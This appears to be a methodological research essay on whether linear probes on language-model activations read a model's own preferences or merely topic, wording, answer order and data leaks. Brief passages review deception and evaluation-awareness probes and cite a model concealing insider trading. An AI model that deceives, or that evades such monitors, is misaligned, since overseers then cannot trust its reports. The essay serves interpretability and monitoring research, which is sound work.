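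The cosine is also a rather indirect measure. Gilg and colleagues point out, when comparing probes for different personas, that two probes can have quite different weights and still read equivalent features, because the entries of an activation vector are correlated. The agreement between directions doesn't establish how well a probe trained without MATH ranks MATH problems, which is what we most want to know.

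### A text encoder as a baseline

A text encoder is a model that turns a piece of text into a single vector, called an embedding. Developers mostly train encoders for search and for judging whether two texts are similar, so texts about the same subject tend to get similar vectors. An encoder has no part in Gemma's choices, so if a probe trained on its embeddings predicts Gemma's utilities as well as one trained on Gemma's activations, the content of the task is enough to explain the prediction.

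In the first report, Gilg used a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Across held-out topics, its correlation with Gemma's utilities was 0.35, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. Gilg inferred that the task's meaning explains some of the preference signal but not most of it.

A reader objected in the comments that an encoder with 22 million parameters was not a fair baseline. Gemma has 27 billion, more than a thousand times as many, so we would expect it to represent a task more richly. The reader suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has 8 billion. Gilg agreed, ran it, and reported that it nearly matched the pre-trained version of Gemma, which scored 0.63.

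Switching to the larger encoder roughly tripled the share of variance in utilities that the text seemed to explain, from 12% (a correlation of 0.35) to 40% (a correlation of 0.63). The tasks and utilities were the same, so the earlier figure mostly reflected the limits of the small encoder. The larger encoder's figure is still only a lower bound on what someone could predict from the text, which is everything according to Pimentel and colleagues' argument.

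The later paper uses the 8-billion-parameter encoder throughout. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both beat it in correlation and pairwise accuracy, and the gap widens when the researchers leave topics out, as one would expect if the encoder relies more on topic-specific cues. The probes' advantage on the original pool is less interesting, because a larger model might win there just by recognising the same topics more precisely.

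### What the encoder may be reading

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an encoder could predict human preferences fairly well from a few simple features of the text. The study examined seven datasets of choices between two replies. Language models wrote most of the replies and people made most of the choices, though one dataset consists of comments by Reddit users. The researchers computed an embedding for each reply, subtracted one from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each vector using a short list of active features, which are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. Here it had 32 features for each dataset, of which about four were active for a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature, for example as "refuses user's request", and the researchers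 checked these descriptions against new pairs.

A simple classifier using only these features achieved 84% of the full embeddings' improvement over guessing, and 67% of the improvement achieved by a reward model that the researchers trained directly on the choices. These percentages are based on AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On average, the simple classifier's AUC was 0.672 and the reward model's was 0.766.

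These are mostly human choices between replies, so the percentages don't carry over to a model's choices between tasks, but the method would. A researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the tasks, predict Gemma's utilities from the named features, and see which features contribute most to the prediction. If "asks for help with a crime" and "competition maths problem" account for most of the encoder's score, the encoder is a topic and harm detector. A single correlation for the whole embedding isn't enough to identify which features are responsible.

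Movva and colleagues also show that the features one finds depend on what varies in the data. In one dataset, a single model wrote several replies meant to express different values, and these differed mainly in content. In another, with replies from 21 models, they differed more in style and in whether the model answered at all. Preferences also reversed between datasets, with people on Reddit favouring jokes and informality and raters in two other datasets marking them down. A probe trained on one dataset can therefore learn a rule that is wrong for another, and a strong result on a mixed pool does not rule this out.

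### What beating the encoder shows

Gilg and colleagues intend the encoder as a strong descriptive baseline but acknowledge it may be partly evaluative. They fit its probe to the same utilities as the probe on Gemma, and general knowledge of what people consider good or bad helps with modelling language.

In one experiment that supports this, they took harmful requests from BailBench and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless request on the same topic. At the end of the user's turn, the encoder separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones better than the preference vector did. Topic can't explain this result, because both requests in a pair have the same topic. The encoder must represent something closer to harmfulness, which its probe uses to predict what Gemma likes. The encoder also did nearly as well as the preference vector on true and false statements, and on political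 ones, when the model was in its ordinary assistant role.

Whether this counts as "evaluative" depends on the definition. Gilg and colleagues use the word only for how favourable something is to the model itself. The encoder receives the same conversation as Gemma, including any persona prompt, but has no access to what Gemma computes from it. It probably encodes something closer to how people in general would judge these requests. Under their definition, that is a descriptive fact about the text, though it predicts Gemma's preferences very well. It seems better to say that the baseline includes conventional human judgements along with topic. This makes the baseline harder to beat and also fairer, since a preference probe could mistakenly read whether people would disapprove of a request.

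Beating the encoder still doesn't show that Gemma's activations contain an evaluation. Gemma is larger than the encoder, and its training favours representing information that an encoder doesn't need. Information about how hard a maths problem is and what a solution would look like helps a model answer the problem, but is of little use to an encoder built to find similar texts. Movva and colleagues left questions with objectively correct answers out of their study partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. Difficulty is descriptive, varies within every topic and plausibly affects what a model chooses. A probe that read topic, harmfulness and difficulty might therefore beat the encoder on familiar topics, and by more on new ones, as the real probes do.

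Researchers could strengthen the baseline by measuring how often Gemma solves each task, how long its answers are and how often it refuses, then adding these numbers to the embedding before fitting the baseline probe. Any advantage that Gemma's activations still had would be harder to explain by description alone. Researchers could also fit the baseline first and test how well Gemma's activations predict the part of the utilities that the baseline fails to predict. Both tests could rule out some confounds, but neither can rule out all of them. The encoder also does not track Gemma's preferences when an evil persona reverses them, which is probably stronger evidence than any gap in correlation.

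### Why the pre-trained model predicts preferences

A pre-trained model has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It continues text and has no settled character of its own. Gilg trained a probe on the activations of pre-trained Gemma to predict the utilities of the finished assistant. The probe scored 0.63 on held-out topics, as mentioned above. Its score dropped much more from familiar to new topics than the score of the probe trained on the assistant's activations.

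The pre-trained model didn't make the choices, and it isn't obvious that it prefers anything, yet its activations predict the assistant's preferences fairly well, even on topics missing from the training data. This is a problem for the view that the probes find a model's own preferences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggests two explanations.

On one reading, a language model already learns evaluative representations in pre-training. To predict text written by many kinds of people, it has to track what the current speaker wants, so it may learn a general way to represent the values of whatever role it is playing. Assistant training would then mostly select one role, and the model would represent the assistant's preferences in the same way. Those preferences would belong to the assistant character rather than to the network that plays it.

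The other reading is that the pre-trained model has only descriptive features, though these are elaborate and correlate closely with value. Gilg compares this to a system that represents "this action leads to food". That representation would track what an animal wants very well without representing wanting. Later training might then connect such features to the model's choices and make them evaluative.

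The encoder result favours the descriptive reading. An encoder with 8 billion parameters nearly matches the pre-trained model, and Gilg reports that it does well and badly on much the same topics. An encoder isn't playing a character when it embeds a task, so the simplest explanation is that both models represent the task's content and that content predicts preferences to this degree. The evidence isn't decisive, because Qwen's developers built the encoder from a pre-trained language model, and it could have inherited any machinery for playing roles that such models have.

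The remaining gap, from 0.63 to 0.82, could come from better descriptive features rather than from the assistant's preferences. It is largest for harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, maths and coding, which developers concentrate on when they train an assistant. That training may shape preferences, but it also teaches a model to recognise a harmful request and to work out what a coding question needs, so it should improve descriptive features in the same areas.

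Another problem is that Gilg read the two models' activations at different tokens. The assistant's came from a special token that marks the start of the model's turn, and the pre-trained model's came from the last ordinary token of the prompt, because the pre-trained model had never learned to use the special one. When the same reader asked about this, Gilg considered averaging over the whole prompt, but noted that even a clearly better result for the assistant would leave another explanation open. Assistant training may simply teach a model to gather information about the request at the boundary between turns. A probe that reads one token would then do better on the assistant, whether or not that information was evaluative.

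### Swapping activations between two models

The reader proposed a test that avoids the comparison with a pre-trained model. It uses two assistants, A and B, with different preferences. The first probe predicts A's utilities from A's activations, the second predicts A's utilities from B's activations, and the third predicts B's utilities from A's activations. If the probes only read the text, it shouldn't matter much whose activations they use. If A's activations contain A's own evaluation, the first probe should do best. The idea comes from research on introspection, which tests whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can.

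A win for the probe within A is not enough, because A might have better representations in general or less noisy utilities. The correlations below are invented for two models whose activations encode only the text. Using A's activations raises the correlation by 0.06, and predicting A's utilities raises it by 0.10.

| Source of activations | Predicting A's utilities | Predicting B's utilities |
|---|---|---|
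| Model A | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The probe within A beats both of the probes that cross between models, so the result passes the test, even though neither model's activations contain anything about its own preferences. The problem shows up when we include the fourth probe, which predicts B's utilities from B's activations. If each model encodes its own evaluation, the two within-model probes should do better on average than the two cross-model probes, but both averages are 0.78.

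Gilg replied that models tend to have similar preferences, which would make strong conclusions difficult, and planned to try the test on models that differ enough. If the utilities of A and B correlate at 0.9, a perfect reading of B's preferences predicts A's with a correlation of 0.9, so a probe on A's own activations can do little better. It would help to score the probes on the tasks that A and B rank most differently, and to train both probes on the same topics so that neither benefits from better examples.

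If probes did predict each model's utilities better from its own activations than from the other model's, reading the topic would not fully explain the result, because both models receive the same tasks. But A's activations at the end of a prompt also carry information about the reply A is about to write. If A refuses certain requests that B answers, a probe could predict A's utilities better from A's activations than from B's just by detecting the coming refusal.

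## Probes that read wording and style, and paraphrase tests

In the task pool that Gilg and colleagues used, certain wordings are associated with dislike. Their paper lists the three least-liked tasks for the Assistant and for each of six personas, 21 in all. Eight are harmful requests that open with "How do I", "How can I" or "What", and six of these contain a form of "bribe", "exploit" or "scam". The other 13 tasks are harmless, and each opens with an instruction such as "Write" or "Generate". A probe could learn to predict dislike from a few such words, or from the phrasing of a request as a question, without encoding what the request would lead to.

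Individual words are fairly easy to find in activations, at least at the tokens where they occur. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes to identify each token from its own vector. This gets harder in the middle layers, but the paper suggests that wording may still influence the model there. A preference probe reads a token at the end of the prompt, so a word can only affect the probe's score by affecting the activation at that token. Even a rough indication that the text contains criminal vocabulary, without the specific word, would be enough.

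### A baseline that only counts words

The check that takes the least compute is a bag-of-words baseline, which doesn't use the language model. It turns each text into a list of word counts, ignoring word order, and fits the same kind of formula to the counts that a linear probe fits to activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a clear example for probes that detect unsafe prompts. Its baseline counts each word, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts and more to rare ones (TF-IDF), and learns one coefficient per word. The paper also tests baselines that use adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or only the length of the prompt. Character sequences did best, perhaps because related words such as "bribe" and "bribery" share most of theirs.

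For a preference probe, the baseline would predict utility as

μ̂ = b + Σ vₖcₖ

where cₖ is the weighted count of word k in the task and vₖ is the coefficient for that word. The researcher fits it with ridge regression on the same tasks as the probe and leaves out the same topics. Gilg and colleagues compare their probes with a text encoder but report no word-count baseline. An encoder will usually predict better, but word counts have the advantage that anyone can read the coefficients. If "scam" and "exploit" have the most negative ones, the researcher knows which words to replace in a later test.

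Most results of this kind come from probes that sort texts into two classes, and papers report them as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positive cases a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as its threshold changes. The area under the curve, which Movva and colleagues call AUC, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If two deceptive replies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means that negative cases score higher than positive ones more often than the reverse. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it stays the same if a change of style raises every score by the same amount, even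 though a monitor with a fixed threshold would then raise false alarms.

Classifiers based on word counts do very well on some safety tasks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that uses single words and word pairs reaches an AUROC of 0.90 for toxic text and 0.98 for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). The paper's own probes reach 0.95 and 0.93 on one model, but their task was harder because they were transferred between models without new labels. Word-count classifiers do worse on sentiment, where a negative word can be part of praise, as in "not bad".

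When a baseline that uses only words scores as well as a probe, the probe could be detecting either wording or meaning. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and got accuracies above 98%. A simple classifier on word counts scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. They take this as a sign that the probes may rely on surface patterns. But a probe that detected harmfulness perfectly would also score close to 100% on this data, so the comparison mainly shows that the task is too easy to reveal whether a probe detects harmfulness or wording.

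Test texts with misleading vocabulary are more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which capabilities a user's query requires, and includes 220 queries whose surface cues point to the wrong answer. On these queries, a bag-of-words classifier fell from 83% to 39%, a classifier on sentence embeddings from 84% to 37%, and the probe on Llama 3.1 8B from 94% to 60%. The probe therefore uses something that the text classifiers miss, but its drop suggests that it also relies on surface cues, unless the misleading queries are harder in other ways too.

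### What rewording does to deception and truth probes

The most thorough tests of style have been on deception probes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean text but fell sharply when the style changed. Paper Notes' summary of the paper lists eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and academic prose. It gives an average AUROC across them of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, no better than guessing, for the largest one.

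The paper then added examples in some styles to the training data and tested the probes on styles they had not seen. The average AUROC recovered to between 0.979 and 0.983. The activations must therefore have contained a signal that carries over between styles, which the first probes had not learned because their training data did not penalise shortcuts. Researchers could do the same for preference probes by adding rewordings of each training task, with a newly measured utility for each, so that weights on style would no longer help.

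But varied training data only stops a probe from relying on the features that vary. The deceptive replies in this experiment came from models instructed to lie, and according to Paper Notes, 29% to 41% of the replies labeled "deceptive" may not be deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly anyway. A probe that scores nearly perfectly on such labels is probably detecting the instruction, or the model's intention to follow it, rather than whether the reply is deceptive. The instruction is the same in every style, so training on varied styles would not remove this confound.

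A well-known deception probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) has a similar weakness. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and presented simple factual statements as its own responses. They trained a classifier to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The two instructions differ in little more than the word "honest" or "deceptive", so the classifier could succeed in training by detecting a trace of that one word.

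The probe must have learned more than that, because it also reached AUROCs above 0.96 on cases such as a model concealing insider trading. Yet it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later researchers found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play. One explanation is that the probe partly detects text about deception or make-believe, which would be common in all of these cases.

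Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements. They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than specific content. The subject of the statements does seem to matter little, but the results fit equally well with each probe learning something about the wording of its instruction, since changing the kind of deception also changes the words.

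Truth probes also work less well when the way a statement is written changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. On the unaltered statements in the simplest dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false with an AUC of at least 0.96. For most of the changes, the AUC fell further as the text became less probable under the model. Translation lowered the AUC considerably even though the translated text was not noticeably less probable.

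Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered set, so the drop occurred because the activations separated true from false less well, not because the probe's weights suited only the original wording. Most preference researchers would want to start by keeping the weights fixed, because that tests the probe they plan to use. If the fixed probe fails on reworded tasks and a newly trained one succeeds, the fixed probe learned a shortcut. If both fail, the rewording may have removed the signal, perhaps because the model no longer understands the task.

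In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five small models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, then trained probes to tell the versions apart. The AUC was 1.000 for four of the models and 0.9997 for the fifth, but it fell nearly to chance when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions. The experiment reveals little about honesty, because it compares two models rather than two states of one model, and fine-tuning changes activations strongly whatever the data. It does show that an almost perfect score can depend on how the questions are worded.

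### A paraphrase test for a preference probe

Nobody seems to have published a paraphrase test of a preference probe. A reasonable procedure would be as follows.

1. Choose a few hundred tasks that the probe has not seen, from every topic, and fix the probe's weights.
2. Have a language model write several rewordings of each task that change the vocabulary and sentence structure but ask for the same work.
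3. Have other models check that each rewording keeps the meaning and really does change the wording, with people checking a sample. Discard the failures.
4. Measure the model's choices again for every version, and measure the original wording twice.
5. Record the probe's score for every version at the usual layer and token.
6. Compare the changes in score with the changes in choice.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) shows a practical way to do the second and third steps. One model rewrote each of 285 prompts without answering it. Two other models then independently judged whether the rewrite kept the original's meaning and every constraint, was natural English, and differed substantially from the original. The final comparison covered 262 prompts.

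*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested scores that rate how well a written explanation describes a feature inside a language model. Paraphrasing an explanation often changed its rank, even though the versions' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.945, so embedding similarity is a poor guide to whether a probe's score should stay the same. The scores' reliability also depended on the kind of score and on which model wrote the paraphrases, so it would be sensible to use more than one model to write the paraphrases when testing a probe.

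The fourth step takes the most resources. Skipping it means assuming that the preference stays the same, which is often nearly true. Mazeika and colleagues found that preference rankings in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across seven languages, and also when they changed capitals, punctuation and spacing or added typos. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave models medical cases with a choice between two treatments. Rewording the patient's values changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, and asking again with the same wording changed about 3%. The difference between these rates was not statistically significant.

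*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which measured models' preferences between countries on various traits, is less reassuring. Changing the wording significantly shifted preferences for 34% of the combinations of country and trait, and changing the context in which the model was working did so for 76%. The paper calls the effect of wording incidental noise, which is fair compared with the effect of context, but a third of the combinations is a lot if the aim is to check a probe against these preferences.

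Wording can even reverse a conclusion. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave political questionnaires to five models in several languages. With the official wording, only one model had a reliably negative difference between its economic scores in Spanish and English. After a rewording, four did, although the answers to the two versions were still highly correlated (0.92 for English). Anyone who compares a probe's score for a reworded task with the utility of the original task could therefore blame the probe for a real change in the model's choices.

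The researcher should also compare every version of a task with the same set of reference tasks, so that the new utilities are on a common scale. Asking the model to choose between two wordings of one task is less useful, because the model may default to whichever comes first.

Detecting a small shift in a single task's utility takes many comparisons. If a task has the same utility as a reference task, and a rewording raises it by 0.25, the model will choose the reworded task 60% of the time instead of 50%. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level takes nearly 400 comparisons for each wording, or almost 400,000 for 200 tasks in five versions each. Estimating an average shift over many tasks takes far fewer, so it is better to test whether a type of rewording, such as replacing criminal vocabulary with neutral terms, generally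 raises the probe's score without making the model more likely to choose the tasks.

### How much of the score depends on wording

A single number can summarise how stable the scores are. Let sᵢⱼ be the probe's score for version j of task i, let s̄ᵢ be the average over the versions of that task, and let s̄ be the average over everything. If each task has the same number of versions, the share of the variance that lies within sets of paraphrases is

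W = Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ)² / Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄)²

A probe that gives all versions of a task the same score has a W of 0. Here is an invented example with three tasks, each worded three ways.

| Task | Probe scores | Measured utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 |
| Short story | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Advice on running a scam | −1.9, −1.5, −1.1 | −1.6, −1.5, −1.6 |

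The squared deviations within the tasks add up to 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.48, and the total is 11.82, so W is about 4%. The score for the scam still rises by 0.8 from the first wording to the third, perhaps because the third avoids the word "scam", while the utility is the same for both. The probe is partly reading vocabulary here, but W looks excellent because the three tasks' scores are so far apart.

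W therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Without the scam, it would be 0.16 / 1.375, or about 12%, even though the other scores stay the same. A pool with many harmful requests will make almost any preference probe look stable, so researchers should calculate W separately within each topic.

The same share for the measured utilities is only about 0.2% in this example, so the scores vary much more with wording than the preferences do. With real data, some of the variation in utilities would be measurement noise, and comparing the two measurements of the original wording shows how much. The probe's scores have no such noise, because the same text produces essentially the same activations each time.

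The upper end of W also depends on m, the number of versions per task. If the scores had nothing to do with the task, the expected value of W for a large pool would be (m − 1)/m, which is 75% for four versions rather than 100%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses a related measure, the intraclass correlation, which is about 0 in this case and 1 when all versions of a task have the same score. This makes it easier to compare studies that use different numbers of paraphrases.

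Neither measure replaces the last step of the procedure, plotting the change in probe score against the change in utility for each rewording. The probe predicts utilities, so the two changes are in the same units and should roughly match. If only the score changes, the probe reads wording. If only the choices change, the probe misses part of the preference and may be reading something more stable, such as the topic. If neither changes much, the test gives little evidence about whether the probe tracks preferences, and the researcher needs edits that change the preferences.

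### Small edits that change the meaning

The reverse test changes the meaning and keeps most of the words. For example, changing "my own" to "my neighbour's" in "How do I open the lock on my own front door?" makes it a different request. A word-count baseline's prediction changes only through the coefficients of the changed words, so it will usually move very little. If the model now avoids the task and the probe's score falls to match, the probe is using more than vocabulary.

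Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their harmfulness probes. They used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified at least 98% of the original prompts correctly but only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions, which means they called most of the harmless versions harmful. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

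The first result is a particularly clear case of a probe reading sentence patterns, because the most incriminating words had been removed. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This supports their explanation, but a test on paraphrased harmless prompts can't show whether the probes would still recognise a paraphrased harmful request. A probe that treated anything in GPT-4o's style as harmless would do equally well, so a complete test needs paraphrases of both harmless and harmful prompts.

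Negation works well as a small edit for statements because it changes whether they are true while keeping nearly all their words, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France." Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which truth probes misclassified the negations of statements they were trained on. When Haller and colleagues trained new non-linear probes on negated statements, however, the AUC did not fall. The activations still separated true from false, but the original probes had learned a rule that did not work on the negated statements.

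Tasks are harder to negate. "Don't write a poem about my sister" gives a model almost nothing to do, and the model may avoid it because it is odd. Changing the object, the purpose or the person affected works better, as with the lock. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* does this well in its medical cases. Alongside the paraphrases, it reverses the patient's stated wish, so that someone who preferred treatment A now prefers treatment B. The models' decisions changed far more often after this reversal than after paraphrasing, so the models were responding to the content.

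The researcher also has to measure the choices again after an edit that changes the meaning, because such an edit may not change the preference. Gemma may like sorting a list in ascending order as much as sorting it in descending order, and a preference probe should then give both problems the same score. The most useful edits change only a word or two but change the measured utility a lot. Across many such edits, changes in the probe's score should follow changes in utility, even after the researcher subtracts what the word-count baseline predicts.

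### What a probe can pass without reading preference

A careful paraphrase changes a task's wording but preserves nearly everything else, including its topic, harmfulness and difficulty. The invented probe from the first section, which detects only maths, would give every version of a task the same score, so its W would be exactly 0. If the rewordings also keep the emotional tone, as most instructions to preserve meaning encourage, a probe that detects tone will pass the paraphrase test too.

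Small edits are a stricter test, but they mostly change the model's preference by changing a descriptive fact. In the lock example, the edit makes the request harmful, so a harm detector would pass. Researchers could make the test harder for a harm detector by including edits that change the model's preference without changing harm, such as turning an interesting maths problem into a tedious one. A probe for difficulty might still pass some of those. Passing both tests is good evidence that a probe doesn't depend on particular words or a style of writing, which matters for any probe that has to work on text from real users. It doesn't show that the probe reads the model's evaluation rather than the content being evaluated.

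Paraphrases also tend to keep a prompt's layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test may be responding to the standard layout of benchmark questions, which rewording would not change.

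## Probes that read answer order, format or source

A probe can predict preferences from how an experiment presents its texts, and rewording the texts doesn't change this. For example, the preferred option may always come first, one class of examples may consist entirely of multiple-choice questions, or a stronger model may have written most of the preferred replies.

### One result in two versions

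Kirin (2026), in *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, asked whether a language model's activations reveal which of two replies a person preferred. Kirin trained probes on a frozen model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs the same block of layers up to four times and produces new activations on each pass. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic collection in which annotators marked the better of two replies. The probes were therefore trained to predict raters' preferences rather than the model's own, but the same faults can affect any probe that compares two options.

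The first predictor, which Kirin calls an evaluator, is a neural network with about 5 million parameters. It takes the activations for two replies and outputs one score, positive if the first reply is better and negative if the second is. The second predictor is a linear probe on the difference between the two replies' activations. Kirin published results in April 2026 and corrected them in July.

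| Accuracy | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 95.2% | 63.9% |
| Linear probe on pairs | 84.5% | 56.5% |

The evaluator's first score was suspiciously high for this dataset. Human annotators disagree on an estimated 25% to 30% of the pairs, and reward models trained end to end reach 72% to 75%. In April, Kirin suggested that the evaluator was measuring consistency with values the model had learned, which could be less noisy than the annotators' judgements. In the July version, Kirin withdrew this explanation and traced the inflated scores to two faults.

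### The preferred reply always came first

In Kirin's test, the preferred reply was always the first of the two, so an evaluator could get every pair right by always outputting a positive number. An early version gave every pair a score of about +13 and so reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test data. Kirin noticed the problem after swapping the replies and finding that one pair scored +13.16 in one order and +13.05 in the other. The later evaluator responded to content but still had a large bias towards the first reply.

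Scoring each pair in both orders makes it possible to separate the two. Let s(c, r) be the score when the chosen reply c comes first and the rejected reply r second, and let s(r, c) be the score for the reverse order. Split the score into a content part, which changes sign when the replies swap places, and an order part, which stays the same:

s(c, r) = order + content

s(r, c) = order − content

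Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result gives the content part. Adding them and halving gives the order part:

content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

Any scoring function can be split into an order part and a content part. When the preferred reply always comes first, the evaluator is right whenever the two parts add up to more than zero, and a large order part can almost guarantee that by itself. A fairer measure is how often the content part alone is above zero, which is the 63.9% in the July version.

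For that version, Kirin scored all 8,552 test pairs in both orders. The evaluator was right on 94.8% of pairs when the preferred reply came first and on 19.5% when it came second. The order part averaged +1.26, and its average size was 1.5 times that of the content part. Kirin's figures imply the following breakdown.

| What happens to the pair | Share of pairs | Right with preferred reply first | Right on content |
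|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply wins in both orders | 19.5% | Yes | Yes |
| First reply wins in both orders, content part positive | 44.4% | Yes | Yes |
| First reply wins in both orders, content part negative | 30.9% | Yes | No |
| Rejected reply wins in both orders | 5.2% | No | No |

The third row accounts for all of the inflation. The content part is still a real signal. It has the right sign for 79% of the pairs in which it outweighs the order part, and for 59% of the others.

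Kirin had already compared the two orders in April, on 100 pairs, and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores. An evaluator that responds only to content would have a correlation of −1, but so would one that also adds a constant for order, because adding a constant to either list of scores doesn't change the correlation. Suppose three pairs have content parts of +0.5, +0.1 and −0.4, and the order part is always 1.25. The scores are 1.75, 1.35 and 0.85 with the preferred reply first, and 0.75, 1.15 and 1.65 with the order reversed. The correlation is exactly −1 and the accuracy in the original order is 100%, even though the content part is wrong for the third pair.

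More generally, the covariance of order + content and order − content is Var(order) − Var(content). If the two parts are uncorrelated, both scores have a variance of Var(order) + Var(content), so

ρ = (Var(order) − Var(content)) / (Var(order) + Var(content))

A correlation of −0.94 means that the variance of the order part is about 3% of the variance of the content part. The order part is therefore nearly constant, but it can be any size, because correlation does not depend on averages.

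The April version contained two clues. First, a pair's two scores added up to +2.51 on average instead of zero, which implies an average order part of about 1.25. Kirin described this offset as harmless as long as the replies stayed in the same order, but that is when it inflates accuracy. Second, the version of the evaluator that scored 95.2% in the test had a training accuracy of only 64%. The April text treats the lower figure as an artefact of randomly swapping half of the pairs during training, but 64% was much closer to the corrected value. The July text says instead that the preferred reply also came first during training, which contradicts the April description but would better explain how the evaluator learned such a large offset.

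### Test rows made from training pairs

The linear probe has no order part, because reversing the subtraction exactly reverses the sign of its score. Its flaw was how Kirin split the data. Each pair produced two rows with opposite labels, the difference Δ between the preferred and rejected replies and its negative, −Δ. Kirin split these rows at random between training and testing, so the training data often contained the negative of a test row.

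Kirin's probe had at least 2,048 weights and learned from about 1,000 examples, so it could memorise its training data. If it has memorised the right answer for Δ, it also gets the mirror image −Δ right, because wᵀ(−Δ) = −wᵀΔ. If three quarters of the test rows had a mirror image in training, a probe that got all of those right and 56.5% of the rest would score 89%. Such a leak is more than enough to explain the 84.5%.

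The same mistake made another probe look much worse than it was. It judged replies one at a time and was right on only 21.75% of them, when guessing would get 50%. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training data. The two replies continue the same conversation, so their activations are probably similar. A probe that has memorised one as preferred will then tend to classify the other as preferred too, which is always wrong.

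Kirin had treated the 21.75% as a central finding and as evidence that the model encodes preference only as a comparison between replies. With a clean split, the probe on single replies was right 54.2% of the time, and the probe on pairs was only 2.3 percentage points more accurate.

To prevent this leak, researchers can assign each whole pair to either training or testing, then count the pairs that have rows in both. Kirin's corrected protocol runs only if that count is zero. Researchers who use several wordings of a task should also keep them all on the same side of the split. Swapping the order would not have exposed this leak, since the leaking probe on pairs passes a swap test perfectly. The evaluator's training and test pairs were properly separate, so checking the split would not have revealed its bias.

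### Replies cut off before they differ

Researchers usually cut long texts to a maximum number of tokens, which can also make a probe look worse than it is. The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair are the same until the final reply, so cutting the end of a long conversation may remove the only part that differs. The model then receives the same text twice and produces the same activations, so Δ is zero and the probe can do no better than chance on that pair.

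Suppose this happens to a fifth of the pairs, and a probe is right on 60% of the rest. If it guesses right on half of the identical pairs, its overall accuracy is 58%. If the scoring rule counts only positive content parts as correct, every identical pair counts as an error and accuracy falls to 48%.

Researchers can check whether truncation has removed the replies by counting the pairs whose two token sequences are identical afterward. Truncating from the start of the conversation instead of the end keeps the replies. Probes on single tasks need a similar check, because a user may paste in a long document and put the request at the end. If truncation removes the request, the probe reads only the document, while the utility describes the model's attitude to the task.

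### Length and norm baselines

Simple baselines matter more once accuracy has fallen to around 60%, because a weak cue could explain much of the result. In April, Kirin checked two baselines, reply length and activation norm (the square root of the sum of the squared activations). Rejected replies were slightly longer on average, at 169.2 tokens compared with 156.7 for preferred ones. A rule based on the norm was right 43% of the time. Kirin concluded that neither explained the preference signal.

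Neither figure rules out a shortcut at the corrected accuracies. It is hard to tell from average lengths how often a length rule would pick the right reply. If the length differences within pairs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, always choosing the shorter reply would be right about 55% of the time, close to the linear probe's July accuracy of 56.5%.

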